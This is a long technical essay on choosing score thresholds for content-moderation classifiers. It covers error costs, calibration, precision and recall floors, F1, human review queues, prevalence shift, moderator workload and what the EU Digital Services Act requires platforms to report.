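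Applying the cut-off to uncalibrated scores can have the opposite effect to the one the platform intends. On the invented platform, a raw score of 0.90 falls in a band where only 11% of posts are harmful. Removing posts with an 11% chance of harm makes sense only if a miss is about eight times as bad as a wrongful removal. For a classifier that ranks well but gives poor probabilities, Elkan advises finding the raw threshold that corresponds to the desired probability empirically. On this platform, that raw threshold is 0.98.

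Deciding the ratio of the two error costs is harder. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) asked social media users how strongly they agreed or disagreed with a fictional platform's decisions about 40 tweets. On the study's main scale, the average rating was −16.7 for wrongly flagged posts and −28.1 for missed hate speech. If these ratings are used as costs, Elkan's formula gives a cut-off of 0.37. Lammerts and colleagues write that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent user punished, but the ratings in their results table contradict this.

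The participants also rated correct decisions positively, giving 18.2 to catching hate speech and 36.3 to leaving a harmless post alone. Elkan's full formula uses the difference between the ratings for the right and wrong actions on each kind of post. This difference is 53.0 for harmless posts and 46.2 for hateful posts, which raises the threshold to 0.53. A platform that used this survey would therefore have to decide whether to count correct decisions before calculating a threshold.

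Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A platform might count the same speech twice, as a cost of wrongly removing a post and as a benefit of leaving it up. That would double the weight of wrongful removals and raise the cut-off, for example from 0.90 to 0.95.

### Setting a minimum precision

To apply a precision floor, the platform needs labelled posts from the high end of its score range. It measures precision at each candidate threshold and chooses the lowest threshold that meets the floor. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because only their order matters. For some classifiers, such as those Tonneau and colleagues tested in their audit of Twitter, no threshold meets a high floor.

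A calibrated cut-off of 0.9 usually gives a precision above 90%, although people often confuse the two figures. The cut-off is the lowest probability of harm that a flagged post can have, while precision is an average over all flagged posts, so it must be at least 90%. On the invented platform, it is 95.7%.

With a floor of 90% on overall precision, the platform can lower the threshold to also remove the 100 posts with raw scores between 0.97 and 0.98. Thirty of these are harmless, but overall precision is still 92% because a larger share of the higher-scoring posts is harmful. If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss, removing these 100 posts is a mistake, because it prevents 70 misses but causes 30 wrongful removals, which count as much as 270 misses.

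A minimum for overall precision leaves more room for wrongly flagged posts as the classifier improves. Suppose a better model flags 1,000 posts with 99% precision. If the minimum is 90%, the platform could flag another 100 harmless posts and still comply. The platform can prevent this by also checking what share of the posts just above the threshold are harmful.

### Setting a minimum recall

A platform can instead set a recall floor, a minimum share of harmful posts that the classifier must catch. The platform estimates how many harmful posts exist, then picks the highest threshold that meets the floor. This suits harms where missing a post could be disastrous, provided that a person checks the flagged posts.

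The rule puts no limit on false positives. In the stratified sample described earlier, estimated recall was 82% at the loose threshold. The next 27,630 posts contained an estimated 368 harmful ones, so flagging them too would raise recall to about 95% but more than triple the number of flagged posts. The recall estimate is also fragile because it depends on the few harmful posts that moderators find among very many low-scoring ones.

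### Maximising F1

Engineers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 on a labelled sample. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a moderation model that scores risk from 0 to 100. The paper uses F1 as the default target for tuning a threshold on labelled data, and also offers fixed thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that with calibrated scores, the best cut-off for F1 is half the highest achievable F1. F1 equals 2TP / (flagged posts + harmful posts), where TP is the number of harmful posts flagged. Flagging one more post with probability p of being harmful adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 as long as 2p is greater than the current F1, so the platform should stop flagging when p falls to half the current F1.

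The invented platform's highest F1 is 0.51, so the cut-off that maximises F1 is half of that, a calibrated score of about 0.26. By the cost rule, that cut-off would be right if a miss were about three times as bad as a wrongful removal. With a weaker classifier whose highest F1 is 0.2, the cut-off drops to 0.1, which implies that a miss is nine times as bad. F1 can't exceed 1, so the cut-off can't exceed 0.5, and maximising F1 never implies that a wrongful removal is worse than a miss. An engineer who maximises F1 is judging how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful removal, probably without noticing, and that judgement changes whenever the classifier does.

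A classifier that can't distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones gets its highest expected F1 by flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues saw this effect when they assigned 26,853 subject terms to biomedical articles and maximised the average F1 across terms. Their system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. A platform that maximises average F1 across many kinds of harm could similarly flag huge numbers of posts for a rare harm that its classifier can barely detect.

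### Using two thresholds

A platform with human reviewers can use two thresholds. It can remove posts that score above the upper threshold, send those that score between the two to reviewers, and leave the rest up. The table compares this design with single thresholds on the invented platform, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Design | Posts reviewed | Harmful posts removed | Harmless posts removed |
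|---|---|---|---|
| Remove from 0.95 | 0 | 1,200 | 499 |
| Remove from 0.70 | 0 | 2,400 | 9,970 |
| Remove from 0.95, review from 0.70 | 10,671 | 2,400 | 499 |
| Remove from 0.98, review from 0.70 | 11,770 | 2,400 | 26 |

Raising the upper threshold from 0.95 to 0.98 prevents 473 wrongful removals and requires only 10% more reviews. It doesn't change the number of harmful posts removed, because reviewers catch those that the system no longer removes automatically.

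Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, look for the pair of thresholds that catches the most positive cases with a limited number of reviews. By their formula, the number of positive cases caught depends only on the lower threshold. A platform with only this goal could meet any review limit by removing everything automatically, so it also needs a limit on wrongful removals.

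Adding the cost of a review, c, to the cost rule gives both thresholds. Review is worthwhile when its cost is lower than the expected cost of either automatic decision:

Review if c / cost of a miss < p < 1 − c / cost of a wrongful removal

Suppose a miss carries a penalty of 1, a wrongful removal 9 and a review 0.1. Reviewers should then judge posts with calibrated scores from 0.10 to 0.989. On the invented platform, they would review all 12,370 posts with raw scores of 0.70 or more, because none has a calibrated score high enough for automatic removal. If the penalty for a review is 0.5 instead, the range narrows to 0.50 to 0.944. The platform then removes 400 posts automatically, sends 1,299 to reviewers and leaves the rest up.

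When reviewers can't read everything in the range, they should start with the posts where an automatic decision would have the greatest expected harm. Muric and Minton show that these are the posts with scores closest to 0.5 if both errors are equally bad. If a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative, they are the posts with scores closest to 0.9.

Real reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 90% of harmful posts and wrongly remove 0.5% of harmless ones, the last design in the table removes 2,217 harmful posts and 76 harmless ones. Reviewers' accuracy may change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulates reviewers who warm up and then tire as they judge a series of tweets.

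Xiaohongshu uses a similar design in production to find risky accounts. A simpler model flags accounts, and a language model then sorts them. Wu and colleagues report that the system automatically escalates about 10% of the flagged accounts, releases some that the language model classifies as benign with high confidence, and leaves the rest to the platform's original process. The system never makes automatic decisions on borderline accounts, because none of the models they tested could identify more than about a fifth of these accounts at 95% precision.

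### Why a tuned threshold disappoints on new posts

An engineer who picks the lowest threshold with 95% precision on a labelled sample should expect its true precision to be below 95% about half the time, because the threshold only just reaches 95% on the sample.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, measured how often a threshold chosen on labelled examples allows more errors than intended on new ones. They used commercial models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity to classify requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages. For each language, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the error rate among automatically handled requests to 5%, then tested it on other requests. With 83 labelled requests per language, the error rate exceeded 5% in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. With 500, it exceeded 5% almost as often, in 49% to 53%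 of cases, but by less, and the average error rate was only slightly above the limit.

Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 can also be unreliable on a small sample. Lipton and colleagues show that a threshold that flags only the highest-scoring post can have the highest F1 if that post is harmful. For a classifier that ranks posts no better than chance, this risk persists until the sample size reaches about (1 − prevalence) / prevalence², which is about 111,000 posts at a prevalence of 0.3%.

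Results can be much worse if the new posts come from a different source than the training data. Lammerts and colleagues calculated how confident a hate speech classifier should be before a platform accepts its decisions, counting only penalties for errors and for human review. On data from the same source as the training set, the best thresholds for three classifiers were between 0.79 and 0.83, and people had to decide 20% to 32% of cases. On a similar dataset from another source, the best thresholds were between 0.96 and 0.999, and people had to decide at least 98% of cases.

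#### Testing a threshold before using it

Testing the threshold on a held-out set of labelled posts gives a fair estimate of its performance. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* uses three separate sets: one to correct for prevalence, one to set thresholds and one to evaluate the result. But testing on a held-out set can only reveal a bad threshold after the platform has chosen it.

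A confidence bound can build caution into the choice itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. For a precision floor of 95%, the procedure could be:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. Starting with the highest, label posts above the threshold and count the harmless ones.
3. Calculate the chance of finding so few harmless posts if true precision were only 95%.
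4. If that chance is 10% or less, accept the threshold and test the next one down. Otherwise, stop.
5. Use the lowest threshold that passed.

If future posts resemble the labelled ones, the chance that the chosen threshold has a true precision below 95% is at most 10%. Stopping at the first failure is what allows the platform to test many thresholds without lowering the 10% limit for each. The invented platform's posts would give these results:

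| Threshold | Posts labelled | Harmless posts | Measured precision | Chance if true precision were 95% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 200 | 4 | 98.0% | 2.6% | Pass |
| 0.99 | 400 | 12 | 97.0% | 3.6% | Pass |
| 0.98 | 600 | 26 | 95.7% | 26% | Fail |

The platform would set its removal threshold at 0.99. Measured precision at 0.98 was also above 95%, but the margin was too small to rule out chance.

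*ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, uses separate data to fix a short list of candidate thresholds, calculates error bounds that hold for all of them at once, and then picks the eligible threshold that accepts the most cases.

This kind of protection needs many labels. To pass the test for a 5% error limit, a threshold needs at least 45 labelled cases above it, even if none are errors, because a threshold with a true error rate of 5% would still have about a 10% chance of showing no errors in 45 cases (0.95^45 ≈ 0.10). Yao and colleagues could almost never certify a threshold with 83 labels per language. With 300, they succeeded in 63% of cases for Microsoft's model and 55% for Perplexity's. For OpenAI's model, they succeeded in only 18% even with 500.

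#### Conformal methods

Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee that is easier to obtain. It keeps the error rate below a limit on average over repeated samples, so the error rate at any one threshold may exceed the limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares this with guarantees that hold with high probability, which lead to more cautious thresholds and typically need more data.

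For a recall floor of 80%, the conformal rule requires (missed posts + 1) / (n + 1) to be at most 20%, where n is the number of labelled harmful posts. This allows 11 misses in a sample of 60. The invented platform missed 12 at its loose threshold, so it would have to lower the threshold slightly. But to be 90% confident that true recall is at least 80%, it could miss no more than 7.

The basic method assumes that the error rate moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. That is true of recall but not of precision, which can fall as the threshold rises. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a paper on limiting unwanted items in recommendations, suggests replacing the error rate at each threshold with the highest rate at any stricter threshold. The Learn then Test method works without this adjustment.

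A related method, conformal prediction, gives each post a set of possible labels. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) explains that the set contains the correct label at a chosen average rate, such as 90%. A platform could act on posts whose set has one label and send the others to reviewers. For rare harm, the guarantee has to hold separately for harmful posts. An average over all posts is almost useless, because labelling every post "harmless" would be correct 99.7% of the time on the invented platform.

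### The Azar study and later work

Some platforms buy scores for several features of a post and combine them using their own rules. A service for children might remove an image if it shows a child and either a weapon or violence. This rule needs a separate threshold for each of the three features, because a score of 0.42 might be high for one and low for another.

*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for setting such thresholds together. The method first replaces each score with its rank, so all the features use the same scale. It then adjusts the thresholds in small steps to increase recall, with a heavy penalty whenever precision falls below a target. The search takes seconds and doesn't retrain the classifier.

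Son and colleagues tested their method on 23,596 items that professional moderators had labelled, all from the live video chat app Azar. The rule combined ten features. At 98.5% precision, recall was 6.5% higher in relative terms than with thresholds set by experts, and 5.6% higher than with an earlier optimisation method. A relative gain of 6.5% would raise recall from 40% to 42.6%, for example. The researchers withheld the actual recall and the share of harmful items as confidential. They also describe no separate test set for the Azar data, so part of the gain may come from fitting ten thresholds to that sample.

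Later work has dealt with this weakness only partly. In their 2026 study of Xiaohongshu accounts, Wu and colleagues also chose and tested thresholds on the same 1,000 accounts, which they acknowledge makes the results optimistic. They then applied the same threshold for risky accounts to a second dataset, and precision was 95.7%, still above the 95% target.

### Separate thresholds for languages, groups and harms

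The same threshold can affect languages very differently. When Yao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 for every language, OpenAI's model automatically handled 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Lower accuracy explains only part of this gap. Even among requests that the models classified correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by an average of 9 to 12 percentage points. In moderation, a similar gap would mean that a larger share of harmful posts stays up or waits for review in Swahili than in English.

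Even when each language had its own threshold for a 5% error rate, the models handled 17 to 19 percentage points more requests in English than in the average other language. Translating every request into English first almost closed the gap at the 0.9 cut-off. Translation might work less well for slurs and coded insults, which Yao and colleagues did not test.

When a single threshold is set on pooled data, the overall false-positive rate can also hide a much higher rate in a language with fewer posts. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026), which is about detecting AI-written text, distinguishes a global threshold from one set for each language. Suppose 90% of a platform's harmless posts are in English, and the system flags 0.5% of those but 5.5% of harmless posts in other languages. The overall false-positive rate is 1%, but a harmless post in another language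 is 11 times as likely to be flagged as one in English.

Differences in prevalence between countries make the choice harder, because no set of thresholds can equalise every kind of error. As shown earlier, the loose threshold would have 58% precision in India and 14% in Kenya if recall were 80% and the false-positive rate 1% in both countries. If the platform requires at least 55% precision everywhere, it can keep the loose threshold in India but might have to use the strict one in Kenya. The strict threshold would wrongly remove fewer Kenyan users' posts, but it would miss 60% of hate speech in Kenya, compared with 20% missed in India.

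Using different thresholds also means that the same words with the same score may stay up in one country and be removed in another. Thresholds based on a user's religion or ethnicity would raise a further objection, because the platform would have to infer those traits. Thresholds based on language or country are less intrusive, though someone who writes in two languages could still have their posts held to two different thresholds.

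Small groups may have too few labels to justify their own threshold. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) found that a system for detecting harmful videos had a false-positive rate 8 percentage points higher for videos with no identifiable language than for English ones. But the group with no identifiable language had only 12 safe videos, the system flagged two of them, and the difference was not statistically significant. Adjusting that group's threshold because of two errors could easily make the results worse.

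Separate thresholds for each harm are easier to defend than a single threshold, because the consequences of errors differ. Threats might justify a lower threshold for review than insults. Scores for different harms may also be on different scales. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of conversations with the chatbot Grok on social media, followed the recommended settings for the toxicity classifier Detoxify: 0.6 for obscenity, 0.66 for sexually explicit content and 0.9 for threats, insults and identity attacks. Such defaults are only a starting point, because their precision depends on the platform's posts.

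Changing the threshold can have a large effect. *HateModerate* (2023) tested Perspective API on examples written or collected for each of Facebook's hate speech rules. For the first tier of rules, Perspective API missed 35% of hateful examples and flagged 65% of harmless ones at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, it missed 62% of hateful examples and flagged 43% of harmless ones.

### When the posts change

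A threshold that works today may fail next month, because the guarantees described above depend on future posts resembling the labelled ones. The table shows how four changes would affect the invented platform at its strict threshold of 0.95.

| Change | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,699 | 71% | 40% |
| Harmful posts double | 2,899 | 83% | 40% |
| A new phrase causes 1,200 more false positives | 2,899 | 41% | 40% |
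| Half of the harmful posts disappear | 1,099 | 55% | 40% |
| Users disguise half of the harmful posts that the system used to flag | 1,099 | 55% | 20% |

Counting flagged posts takes almost no work and would reveal a change in every case, but it can't distinguish an increase in hateful posts from an increase in false positives. Labelling a random sample of the flagged posts can, because precision rises when hateful posts increase and falls when false positives do.

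Evasion is harder to detect. If users respell slurs so that their posts score below the threshold, the flagged posts look the same as they would if hate speech had declined, and a platform that examined only those posts might conclude that it had. To find the disguised posts, the platform also has to label a random sample of unflagged posts or check user reports.

Overall statistics can also miss a change in one kind of harm. *DriftGuard* (2026) monitored comments from news sites over time. Its measure of overall change stayed below the alarm level, and the share of comments the model predicted to be toxic barely moved. But the rate of identity attacks rose by about 3 percentage points, enough to trigger a separate alarm, and the model became more likely to miss toxic comments. Platforms therefore need separate checks for each major harm and language.

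If only prevalence has changed, the platform can correct its calibrated scores with the prevalence formula and keep the same probability cut-off. If users have adopted a new phrase or spelling, the platform may need to retrain the classifier. DriftGuard's results suggest that retraining on high-risk and uncertain examples restores detection better than retraining on a balanced sample. But the platform needs a random sample of current posts to set the new threshold.

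## How many posts people must review

The threshold for human review also sets moderators' workload, because they have to read every post above it that the platform does not remove automatically. If the threshold is lowered, moderators find more harmful posts, but they usually have to read more posts to find each additional one than they did to find the one before.

### The workload formula

At the loose threshold, the invented platform's classifier catches 2,400 of the 3,000 harmful posts. These make up 19.4% of the flagged posts, so it flags 2,400 / 0.194, or about 12,370 posts, which is 1.24% of the million. In general:

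Share of posts to review = recall × prevalence / precision

Tonneau and colleagues use this formula in HateDay, as they did in their Nigerian study, to turn a precision-recall curve into a curve of harm caught against work done. Each point on the precision-recall curve supplies a recall and a precision, and the prevalence is the same for all of them. The invented platform's curve has these points:

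| Posts reviewed | Share of all posts | Harmful posts found | Recall | Posts read per additional harmful post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.06% | 574 | 19% | 1.05 |
| 1,699 | 0.17% | 1,200 | 40% | 1.8 |
| 12,370 | 1.24% | 2,400 | 80% | 8.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 3,000 | 100% | 1,646 |

On this curve, the number of moderators determines how low the threshold can be. A moderator who judges 100 posts an hour for eight hours reads 800 a day. If the million posts are one day's output, the loose threshold needs 15 or 16 moderators. A platform with only six can review 4,800 posts, so it has to set a threshold that only 4,800 posts exceed. Recall would then be about 52% if harmful posts are spread evenly between the strict and loose thresholds, and higher if the classifier ranks posts well within that range. If twice as many posts arrive the next day, the platform has to raise the threshold for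 the same six moderators to keep up, and recall drops to about 43%.

### Workloads on real tweets

Tonneau and colleagues found that moderators using the best public models in HateDay would have to review at least 10% of all daily tweets to catch more than 80% of hate speech. That is 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. Reviewing 10% caught 70% to 90% of hate speech in most languages and countries, but only 40% in Turkish. Reviewing 1% caught 20% to 40% in most languages and countries.

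Reading 5.1 million English tweets in a day would take about 6,400 moderators at 800 tweets each, even if only one person read each tweet. If reviewing 10% of tweets catches 80% of hate speech, then at HateDay's average prevalence of 0.7%, about one in 18 reviewed tweets would be hateful, a precision of 5.6%.

The Nigerian study had a better result at the top of the ranking. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that reviewing the top-ranked 1% of Nigerian tweets, about 9,200 a day in 2023, would catch 60% of hate speech. Training the classifier on Nigerian tweets probably helped. A dozen moderators could read 9,200 tweets a day once. Reviewing 10% would raise recall only to 76%, and moderators would read about 350 additional tweets for each additional hateful one, compared with about 625 if they read tweets at random. The sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, so the 95% interval for the 60%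 figure is about 45% to 72%.

### Simulating a review team

In their 2026 audit of Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues simulated how much hate speech a team of a given size could stop. The number of tweets the team can judge is:

Tweets reviewed per day = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day / reviewers per tweet

They assumed 100 tweets an hour, eight hours a day and three independent reviewers per tweet, so each moderator accounts for 267 tweets a day. The team reads tweets in order of priority:

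Priority = hate score × log(1 + early engagement)

Early engagement is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. The logarithm keeps a few viral tweets from filling the top of the queue. A tweet with a score of 0.9 and 5 interactions has a priority of 1.6, and one with a score of 0.3 and 500 interactions has a priority of 1.9. Without the logarithm, the second tweet would have 33 times the priority of the first. A tweet with no early engagement has a priority of zero, whatever its score.

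The main outcome is the share of engagement with hateful tweets that moderation would prevent, with engagement standing in for exposure. The researchers took the number of moderators per language from a report X published in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter and renamed it. They assumed that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate speech. The company had cut staff since the tweets were posted in September 2022, so the team at that time was probably larger than the reported figure.

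At reported staffing levels, moderation would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to harmful content across the six languages with staffing data. The reduction would have been meaningful in English, French and German, but almost zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

The researchers then estimated the cost of preventing 80% of exposure, using wages of $20 an hour for English and lower wages elsewhere. For English, the cost was about 1.3% of Twitter's global annual revenue (95% interval 0.3% to 1.7%), compared with a maximum fine of 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act. For German, it was about $21 million, compared with a maximum fine of €50 million under the German law in force at the time. For all eight languages, it was 7.9% of revenue, which is not significantly below Britain's 10% maximum and is above the European Union's 6% maximum.

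### How far the estimates depend on assumptions

Tonneau and colleagues also calculated costs with one reviewer per tweet and with reviewers checking 150 or 200 tweets an hour. The cost of preventing 80% of exposure fell to as little as 0.2% of revenue for English and 1.3% for all eight languages. These checks are simple arithmetic, since cost is proportional to the number of reviewers per tweet and inversely proportional to their speed. All of them give a lower cost than the main estimate.

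Reviewers may work more slowly than the audit assumed. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, reported that about 15,000 reviewers at Meta judged over 2 million items a day in 2021. That is about 133 items per reviewer per day, though the average includes days off, and images and videos may take longer than tweets. At a quarter of the audit's assumed speed, preventing 80% of exposure would cost 5.2% of revenue for English and about 32% for all eight languages. The English figure is still well below the maximum British fine. The estimates also leave out training, management and infrastructure.

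The simulation assumes that reviewers always decide correctly and that the platform acts before more people see the tweet. The timing assumption is especially generous because the simulation ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then counts that same engagement as prevented. A real platform could prevent only later engagement, so the results apply to it only if the tweets that attract attention in the first ten minutes also account for most of the later exposure.

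Engagement is also an imperfect substitute for view counts, which the researchers did not have. In the audit's random samples, 67% of hateful tweets had no early engagement, and Tonneau and colleagues conclude that these generate essentially no exposure. That probably goes too far, because someone threatened in a reply can read it even if it gets no likes or retweets.

### Resources or technical limits?

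The audit attributes persistent hate speech to "resource allocation, not technical limits". HateDay more cautiously concludes that catching most hate speech requires people to review a substantial part of everything posted, and questions whether that is feasible or desirable. Both use tweets from the same day and mostly the same classifiers, so their conclusions must differ largely because they measure different things.

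HateDay measures the share of hateful tweets caught, while the audit's main results measure the share of engagement prevented. The audit also reports the cost of finding 80% of hateful tweets, so the two can be compared directly. In the table, the English moderator counts and the shares of tweets reviewed are calculated from the published figures.

| Goal | Moderators | Share of tweets reviewed | Cost, share of revenue |
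|---|---|---|---|
| English: prevent 80% of exposure | about 1,100 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| English: find 80% of hateful tweets | about 7,100 | 3.7% | 8.2% |
| All eight languages: prevent 80% of exposure | 21,665 | 6% | 7.9% |
| All eight languages: find 80% of hateful tweets | 26,654 | 7% | 16.6% |

For English, changing the goal from catching hateful tweets to preventing exposure to them cuts the review workload by more than 80%. Tonneau and colleagues attribute this to uneven engagement. Across the eight languages, 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of the engagement with hate speech, so a team that finds those tweets can prevent most of the exposure.

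This advantage is much smaller outside English. Subtracting the English moderators leaves about 20,500 to prevent 80% of exposure in the other seven languages and 19,500 to find 80% of hateful tweets. For German, preventing 80% of exposure costs $20.7 million, while finding 80% of hateful tweets costs $13.6 million. This may be because some popular hateful tweets have low scores, so moderators reach them late.

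HateDay defines hate speech more broadly, including attacks on political groups, which probably explains another part of the difference. Even with the same goal of finding 80% of hateful tweets, the audit's figures imply that people would have to review about 7% of tweets across the eight languages, compared with at least 10% in HateDay.

The strongest evidence that resources or priorities were the problem comes from what Twitter removed. Five months after posting, about 80% of hateful tweets were still online. Tweets marked as hateful by all three annotators were no more likely to be gone than those marked by only one (20.4% and 21.3%). If Twitter's main difficulty had been telling hateful tweets from permitted ones, the clearest cases should have disappeared more often. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to be gone than similar neutral tweets, so Twitter could act against some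 violations. Scams may be easier to find, though, because many come from accounts that behave like spammers.

But resources and technical limits are hard to separate, because the classifier's precision determines how many reviewers the platform needs. Doubling precision at the same recall would halve the workload. Tonneau and colleagues say that Arabic and Turkish, where the classifiers perform worst, account for much of the total cost. The audit provides good evidence that Twitter could have prevented far more exposure to English hate speech at an affordable cost. It doesn't show that money alone would solve the problem in Arabic or Turkish, or that a platform could cheaply find most hateful tweets in every language. Platforms' own classifiers may do better than the public ones used in both studies.

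### Reviewers' mistakes and exposure to harm

Many of the harmless posts in a review queue resemble harmful ones, so reviewers are more likely to misjudge them than ordinary posts. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful posts in the invented platform's queue and wrongly remove 5% of the harmless ones. They remove 2,160 harmful posts and about 500 harmless ones from the queue of 12,370. Recall falls from 80% to 72%, and 19% of removals are mistakes.

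If three such reviewers judge each post independently and the majority decides, they remove 2,333 harmful posts and about 72 harmless ones. This takes 37,110 reviews instead of 12,370. Asking for a third opinion only when the first two reviewers disagree would give the same result with about 26,100 reviews. The gain in accuracy would be smaller in practice, because reviewers' mistakes tend to overlap. The audit assumed three reviewers per tweet because its annotators had agreed only moderately.

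Working conditions can add to the errors. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports that moderators often have to decide in 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift. The audit's rate of 100 tweets an hour allows 36 seconds for each. *Efficacy of Utilizing Large Language Models to Detect Public Threat Posted Online* (2024) notes that fatigue and stress can make moderators' judgement worse and less consistent, but it did not measure the effect.

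Reviewing posts can also harm moderators. According to *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026), moderators who view streams of traumatic content have reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, such as intrusive memories. The study evaluates altering images before moderators see them, but this does not help with hate speech in text, which moderators have to read to judge.

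The thresholds affect how much harmful material each moderator sees. A moderator who reads 800 posts a day from the invented platform's queue would see about 155 harmful ones. If the platform automatically removed everything above its strict threshold, that number would fall to about 90, but the platform would wrongly remove 499 of every million posts. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), a survey of moderation methods, describes ways to reduce exposure without changing the thresholds. Platforms can group near-identical posts and mark the part of a video likely to break the rules so that a moderator needn't watch the rest.

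### Deciding what to review first

A small shortage of moderators can cause long delays. If 15 moderators read 12,000 posts a day and the loose threshold sends them 12,370, the backlog grows by 370 posts a day and reaches 11,100 after a month, almost a full day's work. The earlier cost rule for choosing two thresholds gave each review a fixed cost. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies when an automated system should pass cases to experts, points out that with limited capacity the cost depends on the state of the queue. Sending one more post to review delays the others, so a platform should be more selective when the queue is long.

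The order in which people review posts also matters. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a system at Meta in which posts enter queues after a user reports them or a classifier flags them. The system ranks the posts by predicted views, predicted severity and the time a review takes.

#### Combining several classifiers

A platform that uses a single classifier for one type of harm can order its review queue by score even if the scores are badly calibrated. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as moderators, found that human review helps more when a model's confidence ranks its errors well.

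When a platform uses several classifiers, calibration affects how posts are ranked for review. Suppose a hate speech classifier gives one post 0.9 and a threat classifier gives another 0.6. If a score of 0.9 from the first means a 10% chance of harm and a score of 0.6 from the second means a 50% chance, ranking by raw score puts the wrong post first. *Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (2021) likewise notes that a content review platform has to calibrate each classifier's predictions before comparing them.

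Meta had an early large-scale solution. It first gave each type of violation a fixed number of reviewers, then replaced this with one general model for all types. Avadhanula and colleagues describe the next version, which used many specialised classifiers together:

1. Each classifier scores the post.
2. The system rescales each score to predict severity, based on what reviewers decided about earlier posts with similar scores.
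3. It adds a bonus where it has few decisions to learn from, so that reviewers also see some posts it is unsure about.
4. It keeps the highest result, and combines it with predicted views to set the post's place in the queue.

The system updated the rescaling every five minutes, so it could respond to new kinds of abuse. After the 2021 European football championship final, for example, users posted racist comments about Black players, using emojis that are harmless elsewhere. Meta added a simple classifier for those emojis in posts about football, and the system learned from reviewers' decisions how much weight to give it.

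Meta valued each removal as (predicted future views + a constant) × severity. The constant gives a severe post some value even if it has hardly any viewers, whereas the audit's formula gives a tweet with no engagement a priority of zero. In a 12-day experiment in 2021, the new system increased the total value of reviewed posts by 13% with the same reviewer capacity. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.9% to 25.2%. Avadhanula and colleagues estimated that the older system would have needed 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match the new one.

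#### Waiting to see what spreads

Reviewing posts with the most predicted views first can waste reviews on posts that never spread. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) compares three ranking methods used in practice: by the probability that a post breaks the rules, by that probability multiplied by the post's recent views, and by that probability multiplied by its predicted remaining views.

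They show with an example why both rules that use views can fail. Suppose moderators can review one post an hour, and one text post and one video arrive every hour, all of them harmful. The text post would get 2 views an hour for five hours. The video would get 3 views in its first hour and then, with equal probability, either none or 6 an hour for four more hours. The video has more views at first and more expected views in total (15 compared with 10), so both rules always choose it. Moderators never reach the text posts, which leaves 10 harmful views for each hour's arrivals. If moderators instead let each video wait an hour, review only the videos that are still getting views, and spend the remaining time on new text posts, the average falls to 8.

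Gocmen and colleagues' own rule multiplies the probability of a violation by the sum of recent views and predicted remaining views, but caps the prediction so that a small chance of going viral doesn't dominate the result. They tested it in simulations with the viewing histories of 14,041 YouTube videos. It reduced harmful views by at least 3.6% compared with existing rules, and needed 11% to 20% fewer reviews to match the rules based on recent or remaining views. The probabilities of violation were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half the videos in the queue were violations. The savings could differ in a queue like the invented platform's, where only about one post in five is harmful.

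## What platforms disclose about their thresholds and errors

Few platforms publish their thresholds, so outsiders usually have to judge a moderation system by the error figures the company releases. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to include some of these figures in reports on their content moderation. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months.

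### What the law means by "accuracy"

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these down by official EU language. The law does not specify a formula, a test set or a standard for deciding which posts are harmful. Wei and colleagues warned that platforms could choose whichever measure made them look best.

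Wei and colleagues argue that "accuracy" in the EU's Digital Services Act can be read as precision and recall. They start with the AI Act, which also asks for an appropriate level of "accuracy", because lawyers sometimes interpret a term in one EU law by looking at how another uses it. The AI Act drew on guidelines from an expert group, which noted that accuracy may not be the most appropriate measure for every application and gave F1, false positives and false negatives as alternatives. Wei and colleagues conclude that "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act can mean whatever measure suits moderation.

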